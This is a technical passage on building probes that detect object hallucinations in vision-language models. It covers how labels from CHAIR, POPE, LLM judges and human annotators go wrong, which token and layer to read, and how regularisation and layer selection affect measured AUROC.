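| Qwen3.5-9B | 491 | 140 (29%) | 83 | 57 | 0 |

The Qwen models write longer captions and use these words more often, so an error that hardly affects LLaVA-1.5-7B accounts for over a quarter of the count in two newer models. One miscount for Qwen3-VL-8B fits none of the three types.

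Such errors are especially bad for a probe because they are consistent. If the colour "orange" nearly always has the label "hallucinated", a probe that only recognises the word will appear to detect hallucinations. Chen and colleagues left "orange" out of their main results for this reason, and report that their findings hold under further checks for noise in the CHAIR labels.

Removing the miscounts leaves 313 hallucinations for Qwen3-VL-8B, but most of these are doubtful too. Wang and Lai had the model Claude Opus 5.5 judge each case twice from the photographs, without the COCO annotations. It judged the object absent both times in only 58 cases, and once in another 41. In 114 cases the word had a different sense, such as "vessel" in "vessel sink", which CHAIR counts as a boat. In 33 cases the object was in the picture, and in 41 it was a borderline example of its category. The other 26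 were unclear or received judgments that conflicted in some other way.

If an object counts as invented only when it is judged absent twice, 54 of the 500 captions (11%) contain an invented object from COCO's categories, compared with 46% after removing only the miscounts. The same model made both judgments, so it may have repeated the same error. However, when Wang and Lai mixed in 35 real objects as controls, the model judged none of them absent twice, and a second model agreed with it on 54 of 60 sampled cases.

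CHAIR also misses errors. Qwen3-VL-8B described a small black appliance in another photograph as possibly a coffee maker or a toaster. Neither was there, but only "toaster" is a COCO category, so the coffee maker got no label. A probe that scores object mentions loses an example this way but doesn't get a wrong label. If the coffee maker were the caption's only error, a label for the whole caption would be wrong. Matching by category also misses wrong details, such as a mention of several bottles when the picture shows one.

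### Absence from a description

Many images have a written description but no list of objects. *TruthPrInt* (Duan, Kong and colleagues, 2025) had VLMs describe 3,439 images that already had detailed reference descriptions, and labelled an object word as hallucinated if the object did not appear in the reference. This method can label any noun, including those outside COCO's categories.

Checking a VLM's output against a written description can produce wrong labels, because a description contains only what its writer chose to mention. Someone describing a kitchen may well leave out the clock on the wall, and a VLM that correctly mentions the clock would then have it labelled "hallucinated". COCO's annotators worked from a fixed set of categories, so a category missing from their annotations is fairly good evidence that the object is not there.

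When labels are based on people's descriptions of the pictures, a few omissions can make many of the "hallucinated" labels wrong, because real hallucinations are rarer than correct mentions. Suppose a VLM names 100 objects, of which 90 are in the pictures and 10 are not. If the descriptions leave out 10 of the 90, then 20 mentions are labelled "hallucinated" and half of those labels are wrong, even though 90% of all the labels are right. A probe trained on these labels will partly learn which objects people tend not to mention. These are probably small, inconspicuous objects, which VLMs may also tend to name late in a caption.

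### Yes/no benchmarks

The yes/no questions in POPE and AMBER supply the claims to check, so researchers do not have to wait for a model to make them. Each question has an answer key, and researchers get the label by comparing the model's answer with the key. Both benchmarks ask about objects, but AMBER also asks about attributes and relations and includes a captioning task with its own object vocabulary.

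A model that answers "yes" when asked whether an absent cup is in the image has hallucinated an object. Answering "no" about a cup in plain view also contradicts the image, but the model has overlooked an object rather than invented one. Researchers who want a probe for invented objects should use only the questions about absent objects, or at least report the results for those questions separately.

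The reference answers can also be wrong. POPE takes its answers from COCO annotations, so if the annotators overlooked a cup, a correct "yes" to a question about the cup is labelled "hallucinated". Neuhaus and Hein (2025) examined the effect of such annotation errors in *RePOPE*.

Labels on yes/no answers are a poor substitute for labels on captions because the question already names the object. When asked about an object it named in its own caption, a VLM will often deny that the object is present. Vocabulary also limits AMBER's captioning task. Wang and Lai had two independent runs of Claude Opus 5.5 check the nouns in Qwen3-VL-8B's captions for 500 AMBER images. Both runs judged the object absent in 312 cases, and in 153 of these the noun was outside AMBER's vocabulary.

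### A language model as judge

Answers to open questions rarely match the answer key word for word, so Kogilathota and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare them. They gave GPT-4 the question, the reference answer and the VLM's answer, but not the image. They told it to flag an answer that mentioned something not in the image, contradicted the reference or was completely wrong, and to accept paraphrases and correct extra details. Without the image, GPT-4 often could not tell a correct extra detail from an invented one. This matters most for the open questions and very little for the yes/no questions, which are the majority.

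To check GPT-4's labels, three expert annotators independently labelled 200 of the answers. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement. GPT-4's label matched the human consensus on 97% of these answers.

GPT-4's 97% agreement with the humans is weak evidence that its "hallucinated" labels are reliable. The eight VLMs hallucinated on roughly 11% of the questions on average. At that rate, 200 answers would contain about 21 hallucinations, and a judge that never flagged anything would match the humans on 89% of them. GPT-4 disagreed with the humans on six answers. If all six were false alarms, 6 of the 27 answers it flagged, or 22%, would be mislabelled. If all six were misses, it would have overlooked 6 of the 21 hallucinations. The overall agreement would be 97% in both cases.

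### People who mark words

Human annotators can mark exactly which words are wrong, but they disagree much more about this than about whole answers. In the data for SHROOM-Visions, the competition on hallucinated spans, three people annotated each response. According to *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions*, 80% to 86% of the characters marked as hallucinated, depending on the language, were marked by only one of the three.

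Annotators sometimes disagreed about where an error ends. When a response got an attribute wrong and then elaborated with a correct description, they were inconsistent about marking the elaboration as hallucinated. They also differed on what counts as support from the image. Some marked a correct guess about where a photograph was taken as hallucinated, because the picture contained clues to the location but did not show its name.

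Researchers have to turn these three opinions into a training label. Requiring at least two annotators to agree, as CH-Wang and colleagues did for text, would discard at least four-fifths of the marked characters here. Accepting every mark would keep each annotator's slips. A compromise is to use the share of annotators who marked a character as its label y, which is then 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. The probe's usual loss extends to such fractions:

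loss = −y log p − (1 − y) log(1 − p)

For y = 1/3, this loss is lowest when the probe outputs p = 1/3.

Some evidence suggests that the fractions carry information. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* compared the human marks with those of five VLM judges. On average, 0.11 annotators had marked a character that no judge flagged, compared with 2.07 for a character that all five flagged. The average rose with every additional judge, which would be unlikely if the annotators disagreed only through carelessness.

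### Labels from unlabelled images

Wang and Lai train their probe without annotations, although they used annotations to choose which layers it reads. They rank object mentions by risk of hallucination using four signals, one of which is how much the hidden state changes when a grey image replaces the picture. They then assign pseudo-labels, marking the riskiest 12.5% of mentions "hallucinated" and the safest 50% "grounded", and leave the rest out of training. 100 to 200 unlabelled images are enough to start with.

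A pseudo-label means only that a mention looks suspicious or safe by these signals. Against real annotations, the combined signals have an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.85, so some of the labels must be wrong. Labelling a fixed 12.5% of mentions as hallucinated adds more errors when hallucinations are rarer than that. In the blind check of Qwen3-VL-8B's captions, the judge found 58 absent objects if two "absent" judgments are required, or 99 if one is enough. That is 4% to 6% of the roughly 1,500 mentions left after removing the miscounts. If the rate is similar in the training captions, about half or more of the mentions pseudo-labelled as hallucinations are not hallucinations.

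### What wrong labels do to the score

Wrong labels in the test set lower the measured AUROC of even a perfect detector. Suppose there are 100 hallucinated and 100 grounded mentions, and the detector gives every hallucinated one a score of 1 and every grounded one a score of 0. Now suppose that 10% of each group has the wrong label:

| Label in the test set | Really hallucinated | Really grounded |
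|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated | 90 | 10 |
| Grounded | 10 | 90 |

The 100 mentions labelled hallucinated and the 100 labelled grounded make 10,000 pairs. In 90 × 90 = 8,100 of them, the mention labelled hallucinated has the higher score. In 1,800 pairs, both mentions really belong to the same class, so their scores tie and each pair counts as half. In the last 100, both labels are wrong, so the mention labelled grounded has the higher score. The detector made no mistakes, but its measured AUROC is (8,100 + 900) / 10,000 = 0.90.

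The loss is greater when hallucinations are rare. With 100 hallucinated and 900 grounded mentions, the same 10% error in each group gives 90 grounded mentions the label "hallucinated". They make up half of all the mentions with that label, and the perfect detector's AUROC falls to 0.74. In general,

measured AUROC = 0.5 + (a − b)(A − 0.5)

where A is the AUROC with correct labels, a is the share of real hallucinations among mentions labelled hallucinated, and b is their share among mentions labelled grounded. In this example, a is 0.50 and b is about 0.01.

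The formula assumes that labelling errors are random with respect to the detector's scores, but CHAIR's errors don't appear to be. Suppose that, of the 313 cases that remain for Qwen3-VL-8B, only the 58 to 99 from the blind check are real hallucinations. Then a is 0.19 to 0.32, and even if b is 0, a perfect detector would have a measured AUROC of only 0.59 to 0.66. Yet Wang and Lai report an AUROC of 0.92 for their probe on this model's COCO captions. If the blind judgments are roughly right, the probe must be partly predicting how CHAIR will label a word, giving high scores to many mentions that are not hallucinations, such as words used in an unusual sense or objects on the border of a category.

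Random errors in the training labels harm a probe less than systematic ones. If 10% of the labels in each class are wrong at random, a mention whose true probability of being hallucinated is p gets the label "hallucinated" with probability 0.1 + 0.8p. This still increases with p, so a probe that learned it exactly would rank all mentions in the right order, though it would need more examples to learn it than with correct labels. More examples do not correct systematic errors like the one with "orange".

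### Choosing and splitting the examples

Hallucinated object words are a tiny part of what a VLM writes. Duan and colleagues found that about 5.6% of the tokens in MiniGPT-4's captions are object tokens and about 10% of those are hallucinated, or roughly six in every 1,000 tokens. A probe trained on the natural mix of object tokens can achieve a fairly low loss by giving almost all of them a low hallucination score. Duan and colleagues therefore used equal numbers of both classes, with 2,716 hidden states in each for MiniGPT-4. Wang and Lai address the same problem by keeping the unequal numbers and giving the rarer class more weight in the loss.

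The test set should keep the natural rate of hallucinations, because balancing the classes makes precision look too high. A detector that catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 10% of grounded mentions has 89% precision on a balanced test set, but 47% when 10% of mentions are hallucinated.

Training on equal numbers of grounded and hallucinated mentions makes the probe overestimate the probability of hallucination in ordinary use, where hallucinations are less common. In a balanced set, an output of 0.8 means odds of 4 to 1 that a mention is hallucinated. If only 10% of mentions are hallucinated, the odds fall to 4 to 9, a probability of 0.31. Balancing the classes also doesn't remove other differences between them, such as how late in the caption the words appear.

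Finally, the data should be split by image, so that all the mentions or questions from one image stay together. Mentions in the same caption share a picture and much of their text, so their hidden states are similar. If a blurred photograph leads to several hallucinations, a probe trained on some of them can flag the others by detecting features of that photograph, which would not help it with a new picture. *Vroom-Vroom at SHROOM-Visions* split the data by image ID while keeping the mix of error types similar on both sides. Confidence intervals should also resample whole images, as Wang and Lai do, because mentions from the same caption are not independent.

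Overlap can also arise between datasets. POPE uses COCO photographs, so researchers who train a probe on COCO captions may test it on the same images when they use POPE. Wang and Lai checked a published list of 500 COCO test images that other researchers had used and found that they had already used 79 of them in some way to develop their own method. They drew a new test set for their main results.

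## Which token and which layer to read

After labeling the examples, researchers have to choose which hidden state to give the probe. LLaVA-1.5-7B computes 32 hidden states at every token position, one per layer, so a 100-token caption has 3,200, not counting those for the image and prompt. The position limits what information is available to the probe and what a system can still do about a high score. The layer mainly affects how easily a simple classifier can read that information.

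### Five positions in one caption

In the earlier example, a model looks at a photograph of a man on a chair and writes "A man sits on a chair with a laptop and a cup beside him. A bottle and a book lie on the floor." There is no bottle in the picture. A probe could read the model at any of these positions:

| Position | What the hidden state can draw on | What a system can still do |
|---|---|---|
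| Last image token | The image | Ask for a better picture |
| Last prompt token | The image and the prompt | Decline, or use a stronger model |
| "A" before "bottle" | Also the caption up to "A" | Pick a different word |
| First token of "bottle" | Also the model's choice of "bottle" | Go back and replace the word |
| End of the caption | Also the rest of the caption | Flag, edit or discard the caption |

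A risk score from the last prompt token may be enough to decide whether to decline a question. But captions usually mix real and invented objects, and one score for the whole caption can't show which objects are invented. A score from the end of the caption has the same limitation, even though the hidden state there can draw on everything the model wrote. Probes that check individual objects therefore read the hidden state at each object word or just before it.

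Some object words consist of several tokens. If a tokenizer splits "handbag" into "hand" and "bag", the hidden state at "hand" does not yet show whether the word will be "handbag" or "handle". Wang and Lai wait until the word is complete, so they know which object to check, but then use the hidden state at its first token.

### Reading one token early

A system that scores the hidden state at "A" can reject "bottle" before anyone sees it. If the probe reads the hidden state at "bottle" instead, the model has to run one more step, and the system has to remove the word if the score is high. The difference is small unless the user sees every token as soon as the model picks it.

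A better reason for reading early is that a probe on the word itself can learn to identify the word instead of the error. Suppose a model mentions a person 100 times and is wrong twice, and mentions a handbag 20 times and is wrong 12 times. A probe that gives every handbag a higher score than every person has an AUROC of 0.89 without using any information from the pictures. Reading at "A", before the model has received the chosen word as input, makes this shortcut harder but does not remove it, because the model computes the next word from that same state. The likely next word should be especially easy to read from the last layers.

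A probe that reads the state early gives the same score whichever word the model then picks. Suppose the model samples the next word, with a probability of 0.4 for "bottle" and 0.3 for "lamp". If the picture shows a lamp but no bottle, the probe should flag "bottle" and not "lamp", but the state at "A" is the same in both cases. The problem is smaller when the model always picks the most probable word, because the state then determines the choice.

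One system can also use both positions for different purposes. Wang and Lai apply their probe to the hidden state at the word's first token, but two of the four signals they use to label the data automatically come from the position before it. One of these is the entropy over possible next words, which has to come from the earlier position because the model predicts the word from that state.

### One answer token or ten

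In question answering, Zhao and colleagues got better results from the first answer token than from the second or third. *Diverging Towards Hallucination* (Zollicoffer, Vu and Bhattarai, 2025) argues that one token is not enough, because an answer can begin well and go wrong later. Its detector, Multi-Token Reliability Estimation (MTRE), combines the first ten answer tokens. Like Zhao and colleagues' classifiers, it reads the output logits rather than the hidden states of earlier layers.

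A small transformer converts the 32,000 logits at token k into a probability qₖ that the answer is hallucinated. MTRE then adds up the log-odds:

S = Σₖ log(qₖ / (1 − qₖ)), for k = 1 to 10

An answer counts as hallucinated if S is above 0. Zollicoffer and colleagues use the opposite sign, so positive values mean a truthful answer. If three tokens have q values of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, they contribute 0, 0.41 and 1.39, for a total of about 1.8. A token with a high q late in the answer can outweigh earlier tokens with low q.

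Adding log-odds is correct only if the tokens provide independent evidence. Zollicoffer and colleagues assume this mainly to keep the calculation manageable, but neighbouring tokens share nearly all their context. If ten tokens all have q = 0.6 because of the same clue, their log-odds sum to 4.05, a probability of 0.98, although the clue supports only 0.6. So MTRE's scores may rank answers well but should not be read as probabilities.

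Zollicoffer and colleagues tested MTRE on four older VLMs: LLaVA-7B, LLaMA-Adapter V2, mPLUG-Owl and MiniGPT-4. They compared it with a linear classifier on the first token, using three kinds of label. One kind describes the question, for example whether it is deceptive. Another describes the model's answer, such as whether it counted the circles in a drawing correctly. For the third kind, they showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was correct, and labelled that verdict right or wrong. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four models:

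| Label describes | Task | First token | MTRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question | Deceptive questions | 0.961 | 0.952 |
| The question | Harmful requests | 0.964 | 0.962 |
| The model's verdict | Deceptive questions | 0.786 | 0.824 |
| The model's verdict | Harmful requests | 0.525 | 0.593 |
| The model's verdict | Mathematics with figures | 0.736 | 0.790 |
| The model's answer | Counting circles | 0.871 | 0.924 |
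| The model's answer | Counting triangles | 0.845 | 0.913 |
| The model's answer | Counting line crossings | 0.888 | 0.896 |
| The model's answer | Counting nested squares | 0.527 | 0.916 |
| The model's answer | Mathematics with figures | 0.714 | 0.713 |

The results are consistent with Zhao and colleagues' finding. Whether a question is deceptive depends only on the image and the question, and the model has processed both before it writes anything, so later tokens add little and MTRE performs about as well as the first-token classifier. A counting error, however, depends on what the model writes. In the circle and triangle tasks, Zollicoffer and colleagues told LLaVA-7B to count aloud ("One, Two, Three"). Its first word should then be "One" whether the final count is right or wrong. Because the drawings contain three or four shapes, the mistake becomes visible only several tokens later.

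Zollicoffer and colleagues support this account by comparing the output distributions of hallucinated and correct answers at each token. They use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as the distributions become more different. The divergence tends to peak much later for the model's verdicts than for labels that describe the question. They hypothesize that this divergence is linked to detection accuracy but do not measure the correlation.

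The extra tokens may not account for all of MTRE's lead, because MTRE also replaces a linear classifier with a three-layer transformer. A fair comparison would give the same transformer only the first token. That comparison matters most for the model's verdicts, because the prompt asked for "Yes" or "No" and the first token should already contain most of the answer.

Zollicoffer and colleagues report an average gain of 9.4 percentage points, but the differences in their table range from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of 39 on nested squares. That largest gain is the least reliable. With LLaVA-7B, the first-token classifier had a mean AUROC of 0.60 over four train-test splits, with a standard deviation of 0.35. With LLaMA-Adapter, its mean was 0.38, which is far enough below 0.5 to suggest that the training and test drawings differed systematically. MTRE performed much better despite that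 difference, which is useful, but this does not show that the first token lacks the information.

Ten tokens are too few for captions. In the example, the hallucinated word "bottle" is the sixteenth word, so MTRE would stop reading before the model generated it.

### Layer curves for object words

To find the best layer, researchers usually train the same probe on each layer separately and plot the scores. Wang and Lai did this for labelled linear probes at the first token of each object mention. They used captions for 1,000 COCO and 160 AMBER images, with five-fold cross-validation: they trained on four-fifths of the images, tested on the rest, and repeated this until every image had served as a test image. The peaks of the curves, averaged over the two datasets, are as follows:

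| Model | Number of layers | Best layer | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 32 | 15 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 36 | 19 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28 | 18 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 13 | 0.41 |

Wang and Lai say these curves peak at a relative depth of about 0.4 to 0.6 on every model, but Qwen2.5-VL-7B peaks slightly outside that range. The best depth also varies within a model family, from 0.41 to 0.64 across the three Qwen models.

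The peaks are also quite flat. On Qwen3-VL-8B's COCO captions, the AUROC is 0.898 at layer 4, 0.921 at layer 12, 0.929 at layer 20, 0.921 at layer 28 and 0.906 at layer 36, a range of only 0.031. Similarly, Kogilathota and colleagues report that CH-Wang and colleagues' probes on text-only models reached 95% of their peak performance by layer 4.

A probe at layer 4 could get much of its 0.898 AUROC from the kind of shortcut described above, by learning which objects the model tends to invent. Wang and Lai plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that in shallow layers they group by object category. At layers 20 and 28, hallucinated mentions form small clusters next to real mentions of the same object. If the layer 4 probe does rely on the shortcut, the rise of 0.031 understates how much better the middle layers are at separating a real handbag from an invented one. AUROCs calculated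 within each object category would show this directly.

### Layer curves before the answer

Kogilathota and colleagues measured the query-token state (the last prompt token) at five depths in each of their eight models. The AUROCs for predicting a hallucinated answer are:

| Model | First layer | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-12B | 0.717 | 0.812 | 0.925 | 0.932 | 0.935 |
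| Molmo-V1-7B | 0.768 | 0.859 | 0.937 | 0.935 | 0.919 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.862 | 0.830 | 0.926 | 0.918 | 0.896 |
| Phi4-VL-5.6B | 0.863 | 0.864 | 0.907 | 0.931 | 0.903 |
| SmolVLM2-2.2B | 0.504 | 0.897 | 0.906 | 0.927 | 0.901 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.861 | 0.886 | 0.879 | 0.922 | 0.915 |
| LLaVA-Next-8B | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.903 |
| FastVLM-7B | 0.672 | 0.662 | 0.614 | 0.648 | 0.614 |

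Gemma3-12B is the only model whose score rises all the way to the last layer. Molmo and Llama peak halfway, and four others peak at three-quarters depth. FastVLM scores best at the first layer.

Many of these differences are too small to matter. Molmo's test set includes about 250 hallucinated answers, so an AUROC near 0.94 has a standard error of roughly 0.01. Its scores at half and three-quarters depth, 0.937 and 0.935, are effectively the same. LLaVA-Next's scores hardly change from the middle layer onwards.

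The first column is odd because LLaVA-Next and SmolVLM2 score at chance (an AUROC of 0.50), while three other models already score 0.86. Kogilathota and colleagues call this layer 1 in their text and layer 0 in their tables. If it is the input to the first layer, the vector depends only on the last token of the prompt. That would explain the scores of 0.50 if those models' prompts always end in the same token. The scores of 0.86 would have to come from differences in the last token, such as whether the prompt ends in a question mark, and not from the image.

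Layer depth makes little difference at the last image token, which comes before the question. LLaVA-Next stays between 0.604 and 0.627 there, and Gemma falls from 0.654 to 0.596.

Qwen2.5-VL-7B is the only model in both sets of curves. Its best layer is at depth 0.64 for object mentions and 0.75 for the query token, although the true query-token peak could be anywhere between the depths that Kogilathota and colleagues measured. The comparison is also rough because Wang and Lai used linear probes to check single words, while Kogilathota and colleagues used small neural networks to predict many kinds of errors in whole answers. In both sets of curves, a middle or fairly late layer is usually a good choice and the last layer is seldom the best.

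### Why the middle layers might do best

Wang and Lai suggest an explanation for their curves: early layers hold the most information about the image but have not yet turned it into judgments about objects, middle layers still contain both the image information and the object's identity, and late layers mainly prepare the next word. Two of their other signals fit this account. On the three Qwen models, replacing the picture with a grey image best separates real from invented objects at depths of 0.06 to 0.21, while the entropy of the predicted next word becomes useful only beyond about 0.75. These results show at which depths each kind of information is available, but not that the probe declines for the same reason.

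Kogilathota and colleagues similarly hypothesise that, for the query token, later layers specialise in predicting the next token and compress signs of uncertainty or poor grounding. Gemma's steady rise is a counterexample, unless its architecture is special. Kogilathota and colleagues trained all their probes with one random seed, so some of the small declines could come from probe training rather than from the VLM. Repeating the training with several seeds would show whether they do. Comparing linear and nonlinear probes at the last layer would then help show whether the information is gone or just harder for a linear probe to read.

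Probes on the image features alone work much better for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-11B-Vision than for LLaVA-Next and Phi4. Kogilathota and colleagues also suggest that failures of perception can be detected in some models before the image reaches the decoder, but in others only after image and text are combined. The evidence for this is thin. The image-feature scores may partly reflect which pictures come with difficult questions, and even for Qwen and Llama, query-token probes work far better than image-feature probes.

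### Where the failure enters

Layer-by-layer probes can also help locate the source of an error. If a probe correctly detects from one module's output that an object is absent, but the model still reports it, the failure should lie after that module. *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applied this reasoning to counterfactual images, made by covering one object in a photograph with a black rectangle. The photographs came from the COCO training set, which many VLMs have trained on. LLaVA-1.5-7B correctly classified the object as present in 95% of 500 original images, but correctly classified it as absent in only 49% of the masked ones.

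To find out where the information gets lost, Li and colleagues trained linear probes to recognise whether a picture contains a dog. They used 7,000 normal photographs, half of them with dogs, and tested the probes on 177 photographs with the dog masked. They probed the vision encoder, the projector, and layers 1, 16 and 32 of the language model. In the language model layers, they used separate probes for image and text positions. Each probe's input was the average of the vectors at its positions.

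Inside the language model, probe accuracy at the image positions fell from 100% to 94.9% with depth. At the text positions it improved after a single layer and stayed higher in deep layers, which fits with attention moving visual information from the image to the text. Even the weakest of these probes was more accurate than the model's own answers, which were right for only 80.8% of the 177 images. Li and colleagues conclude that the failure lies mainly in the language-modelling head, the final weights that convert hidden states into scores for each word.

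The test cannot support such a precise conclusion because the dog is covered in every test image. A probe that always answered "no dog" would be 100% accurate. The model has a strong tendency to say "yes", so it could rank images with dogs above those without and still give too many wrong answers because its threshold is in the wrong place. Measuring AUROC on a mixture of images with visible and masked dogs would separate these possibilities. The black rectangles are another problem because the probes' training images contained none.

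There is also a mismatch in what the probes and the head receive. The probes averaged over many positions, but the head gets only the state at the final position when it chooses between "Yes" and "No". The information could be present elsewhere and fail to reach that position. Even if a probe read exactly the same vector as the head, the fault could still lie in earlier layers. The difference between the scores for "Yes" and "No" is itself a linear function of the final normalised state:

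yes score − no score = (w_yes − w_no) · h

If the information lies along some other direction, one can say either that the head reads the wrong direction or that earlier layers wrote the information in the wrong one.

Li and colleagues then retrained only the head to make invented objects less likely. LLaVA-1.5-7B's accuracy rose from 49% to 84% on masked images and from 72% to 83% on all 1,000 images. Their published figures imply that its accuracy on original images fell from 95% to about 82%. Retraining the head clearly helps, but much of the change could come from the model answering "no" more often.

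The most useful result for choosing a layer is that, in one model, information about whether an image contains a dog can survive to the last layer. A weak late-layer probe therefore does not prove that the VLM has lost the information about the image.

### Choosing a layer without inflating the score

The best layer varies too much to copy from another model, and choosing it uses up data. A sound procedure has these steps:

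1. Split the images into training, development and test sets, keeping everything from one image together.
2. Fix the token position, labels and classifier settings, then train one probe per layer on the training images.
3. Compare the probes on the development images, and resample whole images to see whether the ranking is stable.
4. Choose a layer from the middle of the range in which scores are about equal, unless another layer is consistently better.
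5. Evaluate the chosen probe once on the test images.

Wang and Lai use a strict version of the fourth step. They change a layer only if the new one wins at least 19 of 20 paired comparisons on both COCO and AMBER. This prevents chance differences between neighbouring layers from determining the choice. They recommend repeating the selection for each new model on a small labelled set.

When no labels are available, the middle layer is a reasonable starting point for object words. Wang and Lai found that using any layer between 0.4 and 0.6 of the way through the model lowered their complete detector's AUROC by at most 0.004. The drop would probably be larger for a probe used alone, because their detector gives 70% of the weight to the model's answer to a separate question about the object.

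Choosing the layer on the test set makes the result look better than it is. Suppose three layers are equally good, with a true AUROC of 0.81, and the measurements differ only by chance:

| Layer | Development AUROC | Test AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 16 | 0.83 | 0.81 |
| 24 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Choosing the layer by development score selects layer 16, whose test score of 0.81 happens to equal its true score. Choosing by test score selects layer 24 and gives an inflated result of 0.84. Layer 16's development score of 0.83 is also inflated, because it was used to choose the layer, so it should not be reported as the result either.

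The expected inflation grows with the number of layers compared. If all layers have the same true AUROC A and the measurement errors are roughly normal, then

expected best score ≈ A + m · s · √(1 − r)

where s is the standard error of each score, r is the correlation between the errors of different layers, and m depends on how many layers there are (1.16 for 5 and 2.07 for 32). With A = 0.80, s = 0.02 and independent errors, the best of 32 layers would score about 0.84 on average. Errors are not independent in practice, because all the probes face the same test examples. With r = 0.8, the best score would be about 0.82. Trying several token positions and classifiers as well increases the number of comparisons and therefore the inflation.

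Kogilathota and colleagues describe only a training set and a validation set, so they appear to have chosen the best query-token depth for each model on the same questions they used to score it. They report AUROCs of up to 0.93 for Gemma, Phi4 and Molmo, but Phi4 reaches 0.93 only at three-quarters depth and has 0.903 at the last layer, their default. Averaged over all eight models, the AUROC is 0.894 with the best depth for each model and 0.890 with three-quarters depth for every model. If each AUROC has a standard error of 0.012 and the errors at different layers have a correlation of 0.8, picking the best of five equally good layers would raise the AUROC by about 0.006 by chance. The 0.004 gain from choosing a separate layer for each model may therefore not be real.

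## Which classifier to train, and on what input

The default classifier is logistic regression on the hidden state of one layer, with a penalty on large weights. It trains in seconds, so a more complex design is worth using only if it beats this baseline on the same examples. Few papers make exactly this comparison. Their baseline often uses the last layer, which is seldom the best, or lacks a tuned penalty, so part of the gain they report may come from a weak baseline.

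### Overfitting and regularisation

A logistic regression probe on one hidden state of LLaVA-1.5-7B has 4,097 parameters, enough to fit almost any 4,097 examples perfectly, even if their labels are random. With 8,194 examples, it can still fit random labels perfectly about half the time. A perfect score on a few thousand training examples is therefore no evidence that the probe has learned to detect hallucination.

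Perfect separation also means that training has no natural end point. Doubling w and b makes every correct prediction more confident and lowers the loss, so the weights keep growing for as long as training continues. L2 regularisation prevents this by adding the sum of the squared weights, ‖w‖², to the quantity that training minimises:

½‖w‖² + C · Σᵢ lossᵢ

Regularisation favours patterns that many examples share, and a smaller C makes the penalty stronger. Suppose one entry of the hidden state is 1 in a single hallucinated example and 0 everywhere else, and the probe has no other information. With C = 1, the best weight for that entry is 0.4, which raises the example's predicted probability of hallucination only from 0.50 to 0.60. If the entry is 1 in 100 hallucinated examples and in no grounded ones, the best weight is 3.4 and the probability rises to 0.97. Without the penalty, both weights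 would grow without limit.

The effect of a given C depends on the scale of the hidden states, because an entry with large values needs only a small weight. Researchers usually rescale every entry to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on the training set, then choose C using the development images.

*EnsemHalDet* (Miyazato, Kitada and Harada, 2026) provides the best evidence on overfitting in VLM probes. Three VLMs answered 3,874 questions from CRAG-MM and 1,730 from MMMU-Pro, two visual question-answering benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini compared the answers with reference answers, and every incorrect answer counted as hallucinated, whether or not the VLM had misread the image. Training on 80% of the questions gave the probes about 3,100 examples for CRAG-MM and 1,400 for MMMU-Pro, both fewer than the 3,584 or 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

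Miyazato and colleagues averaged the hidden states over all the tokens of an answer and trained an L2-regularised logistic regression (C = 1) on each layer. They did this both with the full vectors and after principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions along which the states vary most. PCA reduced each state to 128 numbers, the length of one attention head's output. These are the AUROCs for the best single layer:

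| Model | CRAG-MM, full state | CRAG-MM, PCA | MMMU-Pro, full state | MMMU-Pro, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 0.755 | 0.857 | 0.807 | 0.845 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.775 | 0.863 | 0.657 | 0.737 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.721 | 0.818 | 0.761 | 0.801 |

Discarding most of the hidden state with PCA raised the AUROC by 0.04 to 0.10. Miyazato and colleagues attribute this to reduced overfitting, which is plausible given the number of examples. The full-state probes already had an L2 penalty, but it may have been too weak. All the detectors used C = 1, and a smaller C (a stronger penalty) might have given much of the same gain without PCA.

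### One direction in text models

Whether a probe needs more than a linear classifier depends on how hallucinated and grounded states differ. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, studied this in three text-only models, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on three datasets of 4,135 to 20,000 examples. They used paired factual and hallucinated texts instead of text that the models generated during the test. The mean-shift direction, δ, is the average hallucinated state minus the average factual one. The AUROCs below are averages over the nine combinations of model and dataset:

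| Classifier | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Position along δ only | 0.834 |
| δ and four other directions | 0.891 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 0.952 |
| Logistic regression after removing δ | 0.499 |

The single direction δ accounts for 78% of the unpenalised probe's margin over guessing. The penalty, with C = 0.001, adds another 0.024.

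Logistic regression also scores each state along a single direction, w, but w can do better than δ by cancelling noise. Suppose the first entry of a state is a hallucination signal plus some noise, and the second entry contains the same noise without the signal. Only the first entry differs between the class averages, so δ points along it. Subtracting the second entry from the first removes the noise and gives a much better score. Linear discriminant analysis makes this kind of correction by estimating how all the entries vary together:

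w = Σ⁻¹δ

For 4,096 entries, the covariance matrix Σ contains about 8.4 million separate values, far too many to estimate reliably from a few thousand examples. Shrinkage pulls the estimate towards a simpler matrix, and with it the method closes about 73% of the gap between δ alone and L2-regularised logistic regression.

Logistic regression is guaranteed to fall to about chance once δ is removed, so the drop to 0.499 does not by itself support Lee and colleagues' interpretation that δ is necessary for detection. When the two classes have the same average on the training set, the weights that minimise the loss are all zero, even if the classes differ in other ways. The second entry in the example above would be useless after δ was removed, even though it had improved the original classifier. The firmer result is that none of the twelve more complex designs they tested beat regularised logistic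 regression. Averaging the probes from the five best layers raised the AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.954, while a method that learns how to weight the layers for each input reached 0.928.

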